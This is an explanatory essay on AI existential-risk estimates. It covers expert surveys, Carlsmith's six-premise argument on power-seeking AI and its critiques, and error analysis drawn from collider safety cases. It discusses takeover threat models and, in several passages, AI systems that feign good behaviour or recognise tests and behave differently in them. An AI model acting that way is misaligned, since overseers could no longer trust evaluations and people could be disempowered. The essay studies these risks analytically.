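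Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many AI experts knew little about the basic ideas of AI safety. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Field attributed part of the experts' disagreement to this unfamiliarity and identified two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. AI Impacts' results suggest that familiarity has a modest effect, since people who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher answers. However, a person can think a lot about AI's effects on society without encountering the technical arguments.

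The newest figures come from much narrower groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard University event a version of AI Impacts' general question. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5% and the median fell in the 40–60% band, about ten times the researchers' median. The audience had chosen to come, which probably explains much of the difference. The Harvard question also included the word "unimpeded", offered answers in bands, and was asked more than two years after the researchers' survey, by which time AI had improved.

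In February 2026, 59 attendees at another event gave a median estimate of 25% and a mean of 34% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. In March 2026, the mean forecast on the website Metaculus was 5% for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 from all causes, excluding disempowerment. *The Economics of p(doom)* attributes about three of those five percentage points to AI.

None of this shows that AI researchers have become more worried since 2023, because none of the three groups is a sample of AI researchers. AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024, and the results would allow a proper comparison, but it had not published them by October 2025.

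### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) sets out its reasoning as six premises with a probability for each, whereas a survey answer doesn't show the reasoning behind it. Carlsmith was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. His argument concerns a single event: by 2070, AI systems that people have lost control of permanently disempower almost all of humanity, and this destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had.

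He considers systems that meet three conditions. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. They also understand the world well enough to see what gaining power over people would let them do. Here, such a system counts as misaligned if flaws in its objectives lead it to seek power in ways nobody intended.

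Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier premises are true, so multiplying them gives the probability that all six are.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
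| 4. Some misaligned systems seek power and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith doubts the second premise a little because collections of specialised tools, with no plans of their own, might do most of the work people want from AI. He gives the third only 40% because researchers have decades to make progress and ordinary testing should expose many problems. But a system might pretend to be better behaved than it is, and competition might push developers to use systems they don't trust. On the fifth, he points out that $1 trillion is the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is very far from losing control of the world.

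He calls the resulting 5% "highly-unstable". Using low values for every premise gives about 1%, and using high values gives about 40%. His central figure moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He also had two doubts about the argument as a whole. Detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong, often in ways their authors never considered, and most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it. He tried to allow for both in his probabilities, but admits that this is hard.

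The 2070 deadline lowers the estimate, because the first premise reduces the probability by a third. Treating that premise as certain and keeping the other five figures gives 7.9%. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, in a note that gives no new figures for the individual premises. Expecting the technology sooner can't explain the whole increase, so he must also have become more pessimistic about a later premise or about routes outside the six.

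He names several such routes. Someone might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive. A system that doesn't meet all three of his conditions might still seek power. He would add a percentage point or two for these routes, a fifth to two-fifths of the calculated figure. He gives no estimate for catastrophes that don't involve misaligned power-seeking, such as the wrong people gaining power with AI's help. Amodei's 10–25% includes those. The 5% also excludes dangers nobody has thought of, although the philosopher Toby Ord has estimated unforeseen risks separately.

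### Whether multiplying steps hides other routes

Carlsmith's model is conjunctive, so every condition must hold for the catastrophe to happen. In a disjunctive model, any one of several conditions is enough, as *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains. The choice of structure can greatly change the estimate. If there were six independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 5% chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%.

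Nate Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, argues that multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps tends to give estimates that are much too low. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risk of losing control of advanced AI. He thinks people drift towards 50% on each step because they want to seem reasonably uncertain, which pushes the result for n steps towards 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares suspects that the multi-step format produced it.

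His remedy is to make the later probabilities more extreme. If the first few steps of a prediction come true, whatever caused them is probably still present, so the remaining steps become much more likely than they seemed at the start. People who estimate the probabilities one step at a time find this hard to imagine.

Carlsmith anticipated part of this objection. An appendix to his report reduces the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and still arrives at about a 5% chance of catastrophe. The appendix also reverses the argument by listing six ways things could go well, and finds a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Soares accepts that the shorter version helps a little but thinks the reversed one doesn't, because humanity needs only one of the six to happen, so a forecaster who gives each a middling probability will put the chance of avoiding catastrophe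 close to 100%.

He thinks a fairer test is to list the things that must *all* go right. His example lists three: at least 20 years to prepare, an easy alignment problem (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), and a competent research culture. Illustrative chances of 50%, 75% and 60% multiply to only a 22.5% chance that humanity survives.

In replies that Soares published with his own comments, Carlsmith concedes some of this. He was already considering linking premises 4 and 5 more closely, because a world with a trillion dollars of damage may be well on the way to disempowerment. But he argues that some outcomes really do require several unlikely things to happen, and that forecasters should then multiply the probabilities of those things. He also doubts that most of the danger lies outside his premises, since nearly every story of AI takeover includes a powerful system,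 an alignment failure and a human failure to respond. He adds that humanity might survive without one of the three listed requirements, so the 22.5% holds only if all three are necessary, and that claim needs a probability too.

Soares puts the three-premise version at 77% and, estimating quickly, the six-premise version at 69%. Doubling the number of premises lowered his estimate by about a tenth and left Carlsmith's almost unchanged, whereas a drift towards 50% on each premise would have cut both estimates to an eighth. This is a weak test, because Carlsmith deliberately kept his versions consistent and both men knew about the problem. But it shows that the number of premises doesn't explain the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77%.

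### Averaging uncertain probabilities

Alex Bates, a health economist, drew a much more reassuring conclusion from the same structure. His 2022 prize contest entry, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, uses a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. He asked about steps like Carlsmith's, but assumed that somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities in every area. He also dropped the 2070 deadline and left out catastrophes that people cause by deliberately giving an AI a destructive task.

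The average answers to the six steps multiply to 18.7%. When respondents estimated the overall risk directly, their average was 23.2%. Bates then picked one person's answer at random for each step and multiplied the six answers, repeating this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. He concluded that the risk is more likely than not below 3%, and gave 1.6% as the best single estimate.

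Most of the products are low because a single low answer makes the whole product low, and no high answer can raise it again. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% would leave the product at 1.3%.

Bates's 1.6% is a geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n numbers. The arithmetic mean is their sum divided by n. If the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 40%, the arithmetic mean is (0.1% + 40%) ÷ 2, or about 20%. The geometric mean is the square root of 0.001 × 0.4, which is 0.02, or 2%.

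Only the arithmetic mean gives the right odds for a bet. If 500 planets each had a 0.1% risk of catastrophe and another 500 each had a 40% risk, the first group would suffer 0.5 catastrophes on average and the second 200. Someone who didn't know which group their planet was in would therefore face a risk of about 20%. An insurer who used the geometric mean to set premiums would collect about a tenth of what it had to pay out.

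In the survey, too, the arithmetic mean of the products equals the product of the arithmetic means when the answers for each step are drawn independently. Random sampling therefore spreads out the results but keeps their arithmetic mean close to 18.7%. The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from switching to a different kind of average and gives no reason to think that AI is safer.

Bates borrowed his method from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who used it to study why humans have found no alien civilisations. It suits that question better because they wanted to know how likely it is that there are none, which the low end of the distribution shows directly. If ten billion civilisations and none are equally likely, the average is five billion, but the chance of none is still one half. The probability of a catastrophe can't be read from the low end in this way, because every possible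 level of risk contributes to it in proportion to its size.

Reversing the model shows the same weakness. If Bates had sampled probabilities for six things that must all go right, low answers would have lowered the chance of *survival*, and more uncertainty would have made the world seem more dangerous.

His result also depends on treating the steps as unrelated. Suppose half of all experts put two steps at 10% each and the other half put both at 90%. Mixing their answers at random gives an average product of 25%, but keeping each expert's answers together gives (1% + 81%) ÷ 2, or 41%. Bates acknowledges that his method is "incredibly brittle" to such links. The claim that the risk is probably below 3% also depends on whose answers are used. When he used only the self-described experts, just 35–40% of the products were below 3%.

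Bates is still right that if the risk is probably either very low or very high, finding out which could be very valuable, because the two cases call for different policies. He suggests treating AI in a low-risk world much as governments treat natural pandemics, and giving up large economic benefits for safety in a high-risk one. Until that is known, a decision-maker who accepts the survey's probabilities should use a risk estimate near 18.7%. There is a separate dispute about whether to base decisions on such probabilities at all.

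### Letting alignment come first

Bates's later essay on model structure makes a sounder case for a lower estimate. Carlsmith's model leaves out the order in which events occur. In Bates's new version, each step takes time, and the result depends on which of three outcomes happens first: a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, a catastrophe from some other cause, or a solution to alignment that removes the danger completely.

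Bates's survey respondents gave a median date between 2054 and 2057 for an AI catastrophe and 2060 for solving alignment. A model that used only those medians would always have alignment solved a few years too late, but about a fifth of respondents expected it to be solved first. Bates drew dates at random from their answers, so that alignment was sometimes solved in time, and held the probabilities of the other steps fixed. This lowered the estimated risk by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%.

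Overall danger fell by less than a third, because part of the probability removed from AI catastrophe moved to other disasters, such as a nuclear war that happens first. Bates also assumed that the solution arrives all at once and removes all the risk, although a careless developer might never use it. But he noted that partial solutions or better tests might lower the risk well before 2060.

Allowing for the possibility that alignment is solved before AGI arrives lowers the risk estimate less if AGI arrives soon. In Bates's model, delaying AGI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halves the risk, because researchers have longer to solve alignment. The 59 event attendees surveyed in February 2026 gave a median date of 2033 for a 50% chance of AGI. For someone who shares their view and doesn't expect alignment research to speed up as well, allowing for this possibility would lower the estimate by less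 than a third.

### How much each disagreement can explain

Estimates of the same event that use the same model structure differ only in their input probabilities. In 2023, a group of superforecasters gave probabilities for Carlsmith's six premises. The table compares their medians with Carlsmith's original figures and Soares's quick estimates.

| Premise | Superforecasters | Carlsmith | Soares |
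|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible and affordable by 2070 | 80% | 65% | 85% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 90% | 80% | 100% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 58% | 40% | 90% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 25% | 65% | 95% |
| 5. Humanity disempowered | 5% | 40% | 95% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 40% | 95% | 100% |
| Product | 0.2% | 5.1% | 69% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Their probabilities for those premises multiply to 42%, compared with 21% for Carlsmith and 77% for Soares, a less than fourfold range. The probabilities for the last three premises multiply to 0.5%, 25% and 90% respectively, a 180-fold range. All of them took seriously the prospect that people will build powerful AI and struggle to align it, but they disagreed about what would happen next.

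The superforecasters' 0.2% somewhat exaggerates the gap, because their median for the whole argument was 1%, and multiplying medians from different people needn't reproduce that figure. The sixth premise is also partly a moral question about how bad a future run by AI systems would be. But the same pattern appears in Bates's survey, where experts and other respondents differed mainly over whether a misbehaving AI would then disempower humanity. Experts gave this an average probability of 75.9%, compared with 57.0% for all respondents.

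Soares's 77% is about 200 times the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction in the 2022 tournament, and this gap can be roughly divided among the event being forecast, the model's structure and its inputs. Judging by the tournament's own questions, a broader event might account for a factor of five. Structure might account for another factor of about 1.5, which is how much Bates's estimate moved when he changed the order of events. The number of steps had a smaller effect for Carlsmith and Soares. The inputs would account for the remaining factor of about 27 (5 × 1.5 × 27 ≈ 200). On a logarithmic scale, the event then explains about 30% of the gap, the structure less than 10% and the inputs about 60%.

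The share attributed to structure is the least certain of these. If most people drift towards 50% at every step, then going from six steps to three raises the estimate eightfold, and some of the apparent disagreement over inputs comes from the number of steps. The calculation also leaves out the effect of the "1 in X" format, which would outweigh everything else if it proved repeatable.

Much of the disagreement over the last three premises is about how societies respond to warnings. Soares expects few warnings, because he thinks an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage would probably be able to kill everyone. He also expects people to waste any warning they get, and points out that the COVID-19 pandemic didn't bring a worldwide end to risky research on viruses. Carlsmith finds that example fairly compelling, but he points to the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl,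 which did far less damage and still provoked a strong reaction against nuclear power. He thinks an AI system that killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it could lead to research bans and even threats of war against countries that kept building such systems. Soares agrees that a disaster like that might change minds, but he doesn't expect an AI to be capable of killing 50 million people without being capable of killing everyone.

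## The probability that the argument behind an estimate is wrong

Carlsmith and Soares disagree about which probabilities to put into an argument about AI catastrophe. The argument itself may also be wrong because it relies on a mistaken theory, omits a factor or contains an arithmetic error. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) showed that for very unlikely catastrophes, the chance of such a mistake can matter far more than the calculated risk.

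### From one in a billion to one in a million

Suppose a scientific report concludes that the probability of some catastrophe is one in a billion. Let X stand for the catastrophe and A for the report's argument being sound. The report's authors reached their figure by following their argument, so it is a conditional estimate, P(X | A). But authors make mistakes, so readers want P(X), which the law of total probability supplies (¬ means "not"):

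P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

In the example of the misconfigured safeguard, A was a single assumption that someone had identified. Here, A covers everything the argument needs to work.

Ord and colleagues suppose that the report has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. The total probability of catastrophe is then 0.999 × 0.000000001 + 0.001 × 0.001, or just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's own figure of one in a billion, and nearly all of it comes from the case in which the argument is wrong.

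The same holds when experts call a catastrophe impossible. They have set P(X | A) to zero, but the second term of the sum remains. Authors can reduce it by adding a backup argument in case part of the first one fails, but they can't remove it, because judging whether the whole argument is sound takes a further argument, which could also be wrong.

### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues split the soundness of an argument into three conditions. The background theory must be adequate (T), the model that applies it to the case must be adequate (M), and the calculations must be correct (C). To estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, for example, an astronomer takes a theory of gravity, builds a model of the bodies that matter and their positions, and then computes their paths. The probability that the argument is sound is

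P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

A theory can be adequate without being exactly true. Newton's theory of gravity, for example, predicts most asteroid paths well enough. The more usual distinction between parameter and model uncertainty does not obviously cover arithmetic slips or the failure of a theory that a whole field accepts. Splitting the argument into theory, model and calculations also shows how small doubts add up. If, for illustration, the theory has a 99% chance of being adequate, the model 95%, and the calculations a 98% chance of being correct, the argument has about an 8% chance of being unsound.

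Failures of all three kinds have happened in serious work. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the model failed. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, the lab's scientists predicted an explosion of 6 to 7 megatons and got 15. Ord and colleagues explain that the designers understood the relevant physics but had ignored the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers were leading experts who knew that a mistake could be deadly.

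Ord and colleagues use Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age as an example of a failed theory. In the nineteenth century, Kelvin used the Earth's temperature and the way it conducts heat to estimate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, about a hundredth of its real age. They attribute the error to radioactivity, a source of heat then unknown. According to American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth*, this popular explanation is wrong, and Kelvin's mistake was to overlook faster ways for heat to travel through the Earth's interior, such as the slow churning of rock. By this account, John Perry, one of Kelvin's own assistants, spotted the mistake without any new physics but failed to convince the scientific establishment.

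### How often arguments fail

Nobody has good statistics on errors in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues collected error rates from elsewhere. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 papers per 100,000. One statistical analysis estimated that the rate would be between 100 and 1,000 per 100,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this estimate as a minimum, since a paper can be seriously flawed without anyone retracting it.

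To estimate how often calculations go wrong, Ord and colleagues started with hospitals, where staff have every reason to be careful but about 1–2% of drug administrations involved a wrong dose. They suggest a lower rate for risk analysts, one mistake per 1,000 simple calculations, because analysts are probably better at arithmetic and have more time to check it. They also cite a sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.

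These rates support a P(¬A) well above one in a billion, but they don't determine its value for any particular argument. Only flaws serious enough to undermine the estimate should count toward P(¬A), and a rounding error may not change a paper's conclusion. But a long argument has many places where a serious flaw could occur. The track records of past risk assessments would be more direct evidence.

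### The collider case

Ord and colleagues applied their method to two particle colliders, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States and the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva. Some people feared that the collisions might produce a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Others feared a "strangelet", a clump of exotic matter that turns ordinary matter into more of itself. A third fear was vacuum decay, in which a bubble of lower-energy space would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. RHIC's safety report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, found no reason to delay starting the collider.

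Much of the reassurance came from cosmic rays. These fast particles from space have been striking the Moon and other bodies for billions of years, often at higher energies than a collider can reach, and the Moon has survived. The physicists Dar, De Rujula and Heinz used cosmic rays to calculate a limit on the risk from strangelets. They estimated how many strangelets cosmic rays would make in open space, assumed that newly forming stars would absorb them, and used the observed rate of stellar explosions to limit how dangerous strangelets could be. They concluded that the risk was less than two in a billion per year of running RHIC.

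Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in that argument. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, or about 1.5 million times the calculated limit. The risk from a flawed argument would then exceed that limit unless the chance of disaster, given a mistake, was below about 1 in 1.5 million.

The physicists also misread their own numbers. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, pointed out that they had calculated an upper limit, not an estimate. The true risk may well be zero, but the limit alone can't exclude a risk of two in 100 million over RHIC's planned ten years. With six billion people alive, that equals 120 expected deaths. Dar and colleagues had concluded that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. That is 50 million times the planned run, and over so long a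 period their limit is compatible with a high probability of destroying the Earth. After Kent's criticism, Jaffe and colleagues, who wrote RHIC's safety report, withdrew their claim that the cosmic-ray limits alone were reassuring enough, though they still found the theoretical arguments against a disaster convincing.

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) described a deeper flaw in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, five years after RHIC started running. The Earth's survival is weak evidence that such disasters are rare, because even if they destroyed most planets, every observer would be living on one that survived. The survival of other planets and very old stars is better evidence against disasters caused by black holes or strangelets, since people on Earth could have seen those bodies disappear. It isn't evidence against vacuum decay, because a bubble expanding at the speed of light would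 arrive without warning.

To repair the argument, Tegmark and Bostrom reasoned that if natural disasters of this kind were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier than Earth. They concluded that such disasters strike a habitable planet at most about once in a billion years, and that colliders add at most a thousandth of that risk, or one in a trillion per year.

Kent identified two problems with this repair in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*. The first is that a hazard which destroys planets only after they form doesn't favour early ones, because a planet's chance of surviving its first few billion years is the same whenever it forms. The Earth's date of formation is therefore no evidence about the hazard. This objection has less force against vacuum decay, which would also prevent planets from forming later in the affected region, and Tegmark and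 Bostrom needed their argument most for vacuum decay. The second problem is harder to answer. Under the RHIC report's most cautious assumptions, colliders might add a tenth of the natural risk instead of a thousandth, which weakens the limit from one in a trillion to one in ten billion.

These mistakes are evidence about P(¬A), though none of them gave any reason to think RHIC was dangerous. Able physicists made them while working on a question of the highest stakes.

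The official *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) concluded that microscopic black holes presented "no conceivable danger". Ord and colleagues asked what a reader would have to believe to accept the remaining risk. Suppose society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of disaster must be below 1,000 ÷ 6.5 billion, or about 0.00000015. If only one in 10,000 arguments as good as the report's contains a serious error, the probability of disaster given such an error must be below 0.00000015 ÷ 0.0001, or 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument, and concluded that the safety report shouldn't be the final word.

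Yet in their opening example they chose 0.1% for the same quantity. That value gives 650 expected deaths, so the LHC would pass the test. The result therefore depends on whether P(X | ¬A) is slightly below or slightly above 0.15%, and nobody can estimate it that precisely. The collider's safe operation since then doesn't show whether it should have passed, because a risk of one in a million would almost certainly have led to the same outcome.

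### Where a failed argument leaves the estimate

One objection is that doubt about an argument could lower the estimate as easily as raise it. Ord and colleagues reply that when P(X | A) is tiny, almost any other value is higher. The second term in the formula can't be negative, so P(X) can't fall below P(X | A) × P(A). In the one-in-a-billion example, doubt can lower the estimate by at most 0.1% of its value but could in principle multiply it by a million.

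This reply shows that the correction is upwards, but not that it is large. Some flaws would make a catastrophe less likely. One LessWrong commenter made this point about black holes at the LHC. The speculative theory that predicts them at such low energies also predicts that they evaporate at once. If that theory is entirely wrong, the black holes probably never form. A disaster requires a theory that is right about their formation but wrong about their evaporation, which is a good reason to give P(X | ¬A) a low value.

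A further objection is that nobody knows P(X | ¬A). Ord and colleagues largely agree, which is why they calculated how low it would have to be and left the burden of proof with those who wanted to proceed. The blogger Scott Alexander (2010) is more definite. In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, he imagines an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999-in-a-billion chance of winning. A programming error or a mix-up between the candidates is far more likely than one in a billion, so nobody should be that confident in the result. If the model has failed, its user is left with the estimate they had before seeing it, roughly 50%.

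On this view, P(X | ¬A) is close to the prior, the probability someone would have given X without the argument. Allowing for the possibility that the argument is wrong therefore doesn't always raise the estimate. For example, someone who calculates that Bob has a one-in-a-billion chance of winning a lottery may have misunderstood the lottery, perhaps because somebody has fixed it. But there is no reason to think they fixed it in Bob's favour, so his chance remains one in a billion.

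Alexander also infers that an argument with a 99% chance of being sound can lower a probability by at most a factor of 100, whatever number it produces, because the prior still applies in the other 1% of cases. This makes some published reassurances hard to accept as total probabilities. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano told an Oxford conference that the black-hole risk was below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even someone with a prior of one in a trillion would need an argument with less than a 10⁻²⁸ chance of being wrong to get that low, so Mangano's figure makes sense only as P(X | A), the risk if the argument is sound.

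The prior is itself a judgement. For colliders, it would have to reflect how often new kinds of physics experiment turn out to be dangerous, but the historical record can't include one that destroyed the Earth, because nobody would be left to record it. For an AI system, it could be the risk someone would assign to an equally capable system whose developer had offered no safety argument. People disagree about that risk too, but they can at least discuss it.

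### Whether doubt needs its own reasons

The best criticism of this reasoning predates Alexander's essay. In *Advancing Certainty* (2010), the LessWrong contributor komponisto argued that the probability of a model being wrong is a belief like any other, so anyone who asserts it needs reasons. Komponisto considered "science has been wrong before" too weak a reason. Scientists can study Kelvin's failure, find his mistake and avoid it, which makes his failure weaker evidence against their own calculations. People who lower every confident estimate out of general modesty are trusting their unease over the evidence.

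komponisto also worried about giving undue weight to whichever disaster somebody happens to mention. Simple arithmetic supports this worry. If every disaster that anyone could name received at least a one-in-a-million probability because the argument against it might be flawed, two million mutually exclusive disasters would have a total probability of at least 2, which is impossible. A minimum probability can't apply to everything.

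Alexander replied in the comments under his essay that modern physicists know about Kelvin's mistakes, but earlier physicists, perhaps including Kelvin, also knew about their predecessors' mistakes and intended not to repeat them. They didn't always succeed. He proposed checking whether the best physicists of 1950 predicted the next 50 years better than the best physicists of 1850 had predicted theirs. If they did no better, today's physicists shouldn't assume that they have solved the problem.

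The history of Kelvin's error supports Alexander's view here. If the account in American Scientist is right, many people learned the wrong lesson from it. They attributed the error to a discovery that had not yet been made, when the flaw was an assumption that one of Kelvin's assistants had already challenged.

Still, komponisto is right that a uniform discount is a poor method. The discount should depend on how many steps the argument has, whether anyone independent has checked them, and whether earlier versions contained mistakes. There were specific reasons to doubt RHIC's safety case on all three counts, but there is almost no reason to doubt a short calculation that thousands of people have repeated.

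### Pencils and self-reference

Some people have objected that the method would forbid everything, because no argument is perfectly reliable and so nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to do this, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, and the two risks cancel out.

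That reply works only where nobody has described a believable route to the harm, and many people have described one for AI. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers the same objection and finds it irrelevant to AI because the claimed probabilities of disaster are very far from tiny. For physics experiments, Kent adds that strict limits needn't stop progress, since more theoretical work and a gradual experimental programme could almost certainly have lowered RHIC's limits a great deal.

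The method also applies to itself, since Ord and colleagues may have made a mistake. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take the report's one-in-a-billion figure at face value, and a 10% chance that they are right and the figure should be one in a million. The combined estimate is 0.9 × one in a billion plus 0.1 × one in a million, or about one in ten million. Even someone who thinks the method is probably wrong should therefore raise the report's figure about a hundredfold.

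### When the correction matters

The effect of doubting an argument depends on the size of the original estimate. In a hypothetical case, a developer argues that a new AI model has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. An outside reader gives the argument a 70% chance of being sound and thinks the risk is 5% if it isn't. The reader's total is 0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 5%, or about 1.6%. In the table, only the developer's estimate changes, while the reader's 70% and 5% stay the same.

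| Developer's estimate, P(X \| A) | Reader's total, P(X) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 1.50% | about 15,000 |
| 0.01% | 1.51% | about 150 |
| 0.1% | 1.57% | about 16 |
| 1% | 2.2% | 2.2 |
| 5% | 5% | 1 |
| 10% | 8.5% | 0.85 |

In this example, the correction lowers an estimate of 10% only slightly, because the reader expects less risk than that if the argument fails. For an estimate of 0.1%, the correction makes up almost all of the reader's total. A developer who refined the calculation until the risk fell from 0.1% to 0.0001% would lower that total by less than a twentieth. Evidence that raised the reader's trust in the argument from 70% to 90% would lower the total from about 1.6% to 0.6%.

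The reader's value for P(X | ¬A), the risk if the argument is unsound, matters just as much. A reviewer can reject a developer's argument and still agree that the risk is low, which means giving P(X | ¬A) a small value. If the reader put it at only 0.2%, the total would be 0.13%, close to the developer's estimate.

Carlsmith's 5% estimate of AI catastrophe is large enough that moderate doubt about his argument needn't change it much. Such doubt could have a far larger proportional effect on the 0.2% that comes from multiplying the superforecasters' answers to his six premises. If there is a 10% chance that the premises miss the main danger, and the risk in that case is 5%, the estimate rises to about 0.7%. This correction is meant for numbers derived from an argument, not for overall judgements that already account for its weaknesses. The superforecasters' direct answer of 1% may already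 do so, in which case correcting it would count the same doubt twice.

### Independent arguments and shared assumptions

A second argument for the same conclusion can reduce the doubt if it still holds when the first one fails. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being wrong, and their failures are unrelated, the chance that both are wrong is 1% × 1%, or 0.01%. But suppose half of each argument's 1% comes from an assumption they share. The chance that both are wrong is then slightly above 0.5%, about 50 times as high, and adding more arguments that rely on the same assumption can't bring it below 0.5%.

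The LHC's black-hole analysis has several such layers of argument. *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) first argues that any microscopic black hole would evaporate almost instantly through Hawking radiation, a quantum process that makes black holes lose mass.

The next layer supposes that the black holes don't evaporate. Most would start with an electric charge, which would slow them down in matter. Cosmic rays would have been making the same objects for billions of years, and the Earth or the Sun would have stopped them. Since both are still here, charged black holes must be harmless. Danger remains only if the black holes can lose their charge but can't evaporate. Giddings and Mangano know of no consistent theory in which that happens, because the two processes follow from similar quantum principles.

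These two layers are not independent, since both rely on the current understanding of quantum black holes. If those principles failed completely, the black holes would neither evaporate nor lose their charge, and the second layer would still hold. But evaporation involves the black hole's horizon, the boundary from which nothing escapes in classical physics, while the loss of charge happens outside it. A mistake about the horizon alone could therefore leave black holes that are stable and neutral, which would defeat both layers. Giddings and Mangano think this unlikely, but they acknowledge that current knowledge doesn't strictly exclude it.

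Their last layer therefore assumes the worst case, that the black holes are both stable and neutral. To grow dangerous, a black hole has to pull in matter from distances much larger than itself, and physicists have thoroughly tested the laws that apply at those distances. The outcome depends on the scale at which gravity starts to behave in an unfamiliar way. If that scale is below about 200 ångströms (20 billionths of a metre), a black hole would grow too slowly to matter within the solar system's lifetime. If it is above about 15 ångströms, cosmic rays would have made black holes that destroyed dense stars, such as white dwarfs, that astronomers know to be at least a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so together they cover every case.

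This layer removes most of the remaining doubt because it doesn't depend on the quantum theory of black holes being right. It still depends on, among other things, the make-up of cosmic rays and models of how gravity might change at short distances. It also applies only to a particular machine. When physicists proposed a collider with roughly seven times the LHC's energy, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) had to redo the analysis in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, and they included ways of making black holes in space that nobody had considered.

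The arguments about strangelets at RHIC were less independent of each other. Kent noted that the cosmic-ray limits also depend on theoretical assumptions about how strangelets form and move. If the theory that rules out strangelets were wrong, the limits meant as a backup might be wrong too.

Ord and colleagues recommend that other people repeat the calculations, that analysts derive the result from different theories, and that a team of critics try to show that the danger is real. These checks catch different mistakes. For example, repeating a calculation exposes arithmetic errors but not errors in the theory behind it.

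The same reasoning applies to arguments about AI. Suppose a developer argues that a model is safe because it fails tests of dangerous skills, and there is a 10% chance that this is wrong because the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them. Adding a second argument, that the model behaves well in tests of its conduct, doesn't reduce the 10%, since a model that recognises tests could pass those too. An argument that the model lacks access to the equipment it would need to cause harm doesn't depend on how it behaves in tests. Even if that argument had a 30% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three arguments fail would drop to 3%.

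## Scenarios missing from the list

In 1975, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. Engineers had meant the systems to be independent, but they hadn't separated the control cables. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) includes the fire among its examples of how experts overlook paths to disaster. An analyst could have perfectly estimated the chance of each system failing on its own and still have missed the possibility that one fire would damage them all.

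Completeness uncertainty is uncertainty about the scenarios missing from a list, so better estimates of the listed scenarios can't reduce it. Experiments show that people assign too little probability to whatever a list omits. Philosophers disagree about whether there is a correct probability to assign.

### Gaps that analysts know about

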